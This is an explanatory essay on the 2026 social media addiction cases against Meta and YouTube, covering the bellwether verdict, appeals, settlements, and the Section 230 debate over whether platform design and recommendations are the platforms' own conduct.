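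On March 25, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found both companies negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. It also found that they had known of the danger to minors and failed to warn of it adequately. Kaley had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not that the apps had caused all her problems. Nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim, and ten consistently did.

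The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, making Meta's share $4.2 million and YouTube's $1.8 million.

These percentages divide the blame between the two companies. Creators got no share because they weren't on trial. Jurors presumably took it for granted that the apps were full of things a child would want to watch. As in the earlier two-by-two example, anyone who takes the creators' work as given and asks what the platform added will blame the platform for the whole coupling.

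In Kaley's case the coupling could have been large. Her age implies that she began watching YouTube in about 2012, around the time it started to favour watch time and some creators responded by making longer videos. She was then a small child with little defence against either change. But the jury couldn't consider whether creators' responses had made YouTube harder to leave.

### Appeals and settlements

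Both companies asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in June. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube filed one six days later. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta's arguments would follow at a later date.

Kaley's case was a bellwether, one of a few test cases that courts try first to show both sides how juries are likely to respond. More than 3,000 similar cases are grouped together in California's courts, and another 3,000 or so in federal court. By early November, none of the other test cases in Los Angeles had reached a verdict:

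- The next plaintiff, a Florida teenager, settled with TikTok, YouTube and Snap and then dropped his claims against Meta. Daily Journal's *Florida minor drops Meta claims days before bellwether trial* (2026) reports that Meta paid him nothing. Meta said he had averaged less than ten minutes a day on Facebook and Instagram.
- Two more teenagers were due to have their cases heard together in the autumn. All four companies settled with them, Snap on November 2, during jury selection.

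Breathitt County in Kentucky, the first school district due to go to trial in the federal litigation, settled for $27 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord*. The next district, in Tucson, Arizona, is due to go to trial in January 2027.

Because other cases have settled, only one jury has decided a question that affects thousands of people. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman compares test cases to statistical sampling and points out that the sample is unreliable when the parties can opt out by settling. Gregory Dickinson, also a law professor, thinks the companies are settling even cases they might win because they don't trust a jury to accept their defence. He considers the defence decent, since a plaintiff can rarely show that one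 particular feature harmed her.

The largest settlement came in August, about a week into a federal trial. Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion over ten years to settle claims by 47 states, as Ortutay and Chan (2026) report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok paying a similar sum and adopting similar protections. Meta also agreed to set daily time limits for children, stop push notifications during school hours, and limit displays of like counts.

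A time limit works whoever is to blame, because it caps all viewing. But apart from controls on harmful material, such as posts about self-harm, none of the terms that Ortutay and Chan list would change how Meta ranks posts, so creators would compete for less viewing time under the same rules.

### Whether design can do harm by itself

Kuhl upheld the verdict, reasoning that design and content can be separated. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Meta's design features had harmed Kaley "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". In April, the highest court in Massachusetts had similarly held that Section 230 didn't bar the state's claims over Instagram because the alleged harm came from the platform's design, not the information it published, according to Mealey's *Massachusetts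 High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026).

This argument has some merit. An endless feed removes a natural stopping point, and a notification interrupts homework whatever it is about. Either feature can keep a child on the app longer than she wants, even if none of the videos are harmful.

Masnick replies by imagining an Instagram on which every post is a video of paint drying. It would have the same endless scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications, but nobody would be addicted. Meta made much the same point when it asked Kuhl to throw out the verdict. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta argued that Kaley was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms.

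The thought experiment shows that design isn't enough by itself, but it varies only the content. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child watches videos of paint drying for one minute a day, with or without autoplay. If the videos are made to hold her attention, she watches for 30 minutes without autoplay and 90 with it. Starting from 90 minutes, removing autoplay would cut her viewing by 60 minutes, and switching to the paint videos would cut it by 89. Both design and content are substantial factors by any ordinary standard, and 60 of the 90 minutes depend on having both.

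Kuhl's phrase is also ambiguous. It could mean that Kaley's harm didn't depend on any particular post, which is plausible, or that she would have come to the same harm whatever the apps contained, which the paint videos refute. Her wording in the finding about YouTube, "regardless of the particular content", fits the first, weaker reading. On that reading, many different creators could have supplied the content the design relied on, so design still isn't completely separate from creators.

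Goldman has a stronger objection, which doesn't depend on what caused the harm. Masnick quotes him as arguing that social media services offer other people's content, and that their settings are editorial decisions about how to present it. On this view, design can't be separated from publishing, and Section 230 protects those decisions even though an endless feed might well do harm. Masnick adds that every search engine, spam filter and forum makes such decisions, so a small site could be sued over the order of its comments.

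In the Massachusetts case, Meta compared Instagram's design to a newspaper's choice of what goes on the front page. The judge pushed back, according to Law360's *Meta's Newspaper Analogy Doesn't Sway Instagram Judge*. The comparison suits ranking much better than some other features, because choosing which post comes first is much closer to what an editor does. A beauty filter is a tool that Meta supplies, and it would work on a selfie nobody else saw. A notification in the middle of a lesson is mostly a decision about timing.

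The federal trial court has drawn roughly this line, feature by feature. It let most of the claims proceed but barred those over features that it considered part of publishing other people's content, which it called "a fairly significant limitation". Meta appealed before trial. In August the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), holding that Section 230 is a defence against liability and doesn't spare a company from being sued. It therefore didn't decide whether the trial court had drawn the line correctly.

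### Whose act a recommendation is

Ranking is the hardest feature to classify because it consists entirely of choices among creators' work. An app could autoplay videos without making such choices, by playing them in random order, but a ranking system can't operate until someone has posted something to rank.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, treated recommendations as the platform's own. A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok recommended videos of people choking themselves as a challenge, and her mother sued. The court relied on a Supreme Court decision from earlier that year, *Moody v. NetChoice*, on whether states could restrict how platforms moderate posts. The reasoning has three steps:

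1. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as the platform's own expression.
2. Section 230 protects a platform only for information that somebody else provided.
3. TikTok's recommendations are therefore its own speech, and Section 230 doesn't protect them.

The third step doesn't clearly follow from the first two. A newspaper's letters page expresses the editor's judgement, but other people wrote the letters. Section 230 was meant to protect platforms when they publish what others write, and publishing involves selecting. AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* also objects that *Moody* was about protecting platforms' editorial rights from states, and that judges are now using it to take away a different protection.

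Other courts have left recommendations protected. In *Force v. Facebook*, the families of five Americans hurt or killed in Palestinian attacks argued that Facebook was liable for terrorists' posts. They lost on appeal even though Facebook's algorithms had helped to spread such posts, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Robertson reported in *Supreme Court rejects lawsuit against Facebook for hosting terrorists*. As of Crouch's (2025) *Algorithmic Recommendations and Section 230*, Amazon had also succeeded in using Section 230 against a suit over its product recommendations. In 2023, the Supreme Court declined to address Section 230 in a case about Google's recommendations of Islamic State videos.

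Judges on the Ninth Circuit disagree with one another. AEI reports that in April 2026 some of them agreed with the reasoning in *Anderson*, although the court's own precedents favour the platforms. Survivors of a racist mass shooting in Buffalo and relatives of the victims say that recommendations radicalized the gunman, and New York's highest court is considering their suit (Knight Institute, *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026). TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, argues in a brief that the plaintiffs are wrongly describing publishing decisions as design choices.

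If *Anderson* is right, platforms lose one legal defence but may gain another under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the more a feed counts as the platform's own speech, the stronger the platform's claim to First Amendment protection. That claim may be weaker for engagement ranking than for an editor's choices. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court said it wasn't dealing with feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour and apply no content standards of their own. A company that says its algorithm only responds to what users do could find it awkward to argue that the results are its own speech.

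*Anderson* allows responsibility to be shared between the people who made the choking videos and TikTok, which recommended them. The Los Angeles approach can't divide it this way, because it has to leave the videos out. But *Anderson* concerned plainly dangerous videos, and it would be harder to apply to Kaley's claim, which didn't depend on any particular post.

Both approaches also start with posts that already exist, so neither deals directly with ranking that gives people a reason to make worse ones, as political parties told Facebook its 2018 change had done. Negligence law could in principle cover that, because a company can be liable for harm it should have foreseen, and Facebook had been told. But the harm would reach users through other people's posts, so the company would have a strong defense under Section 230.

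In August 2026 Meta asked the Supreme Court to review the Massachusetts decision and a similar one from Nevada. According to MLex (2026), Meta argues that Massachusetts is really trying to hold it accountable for what other people posted.
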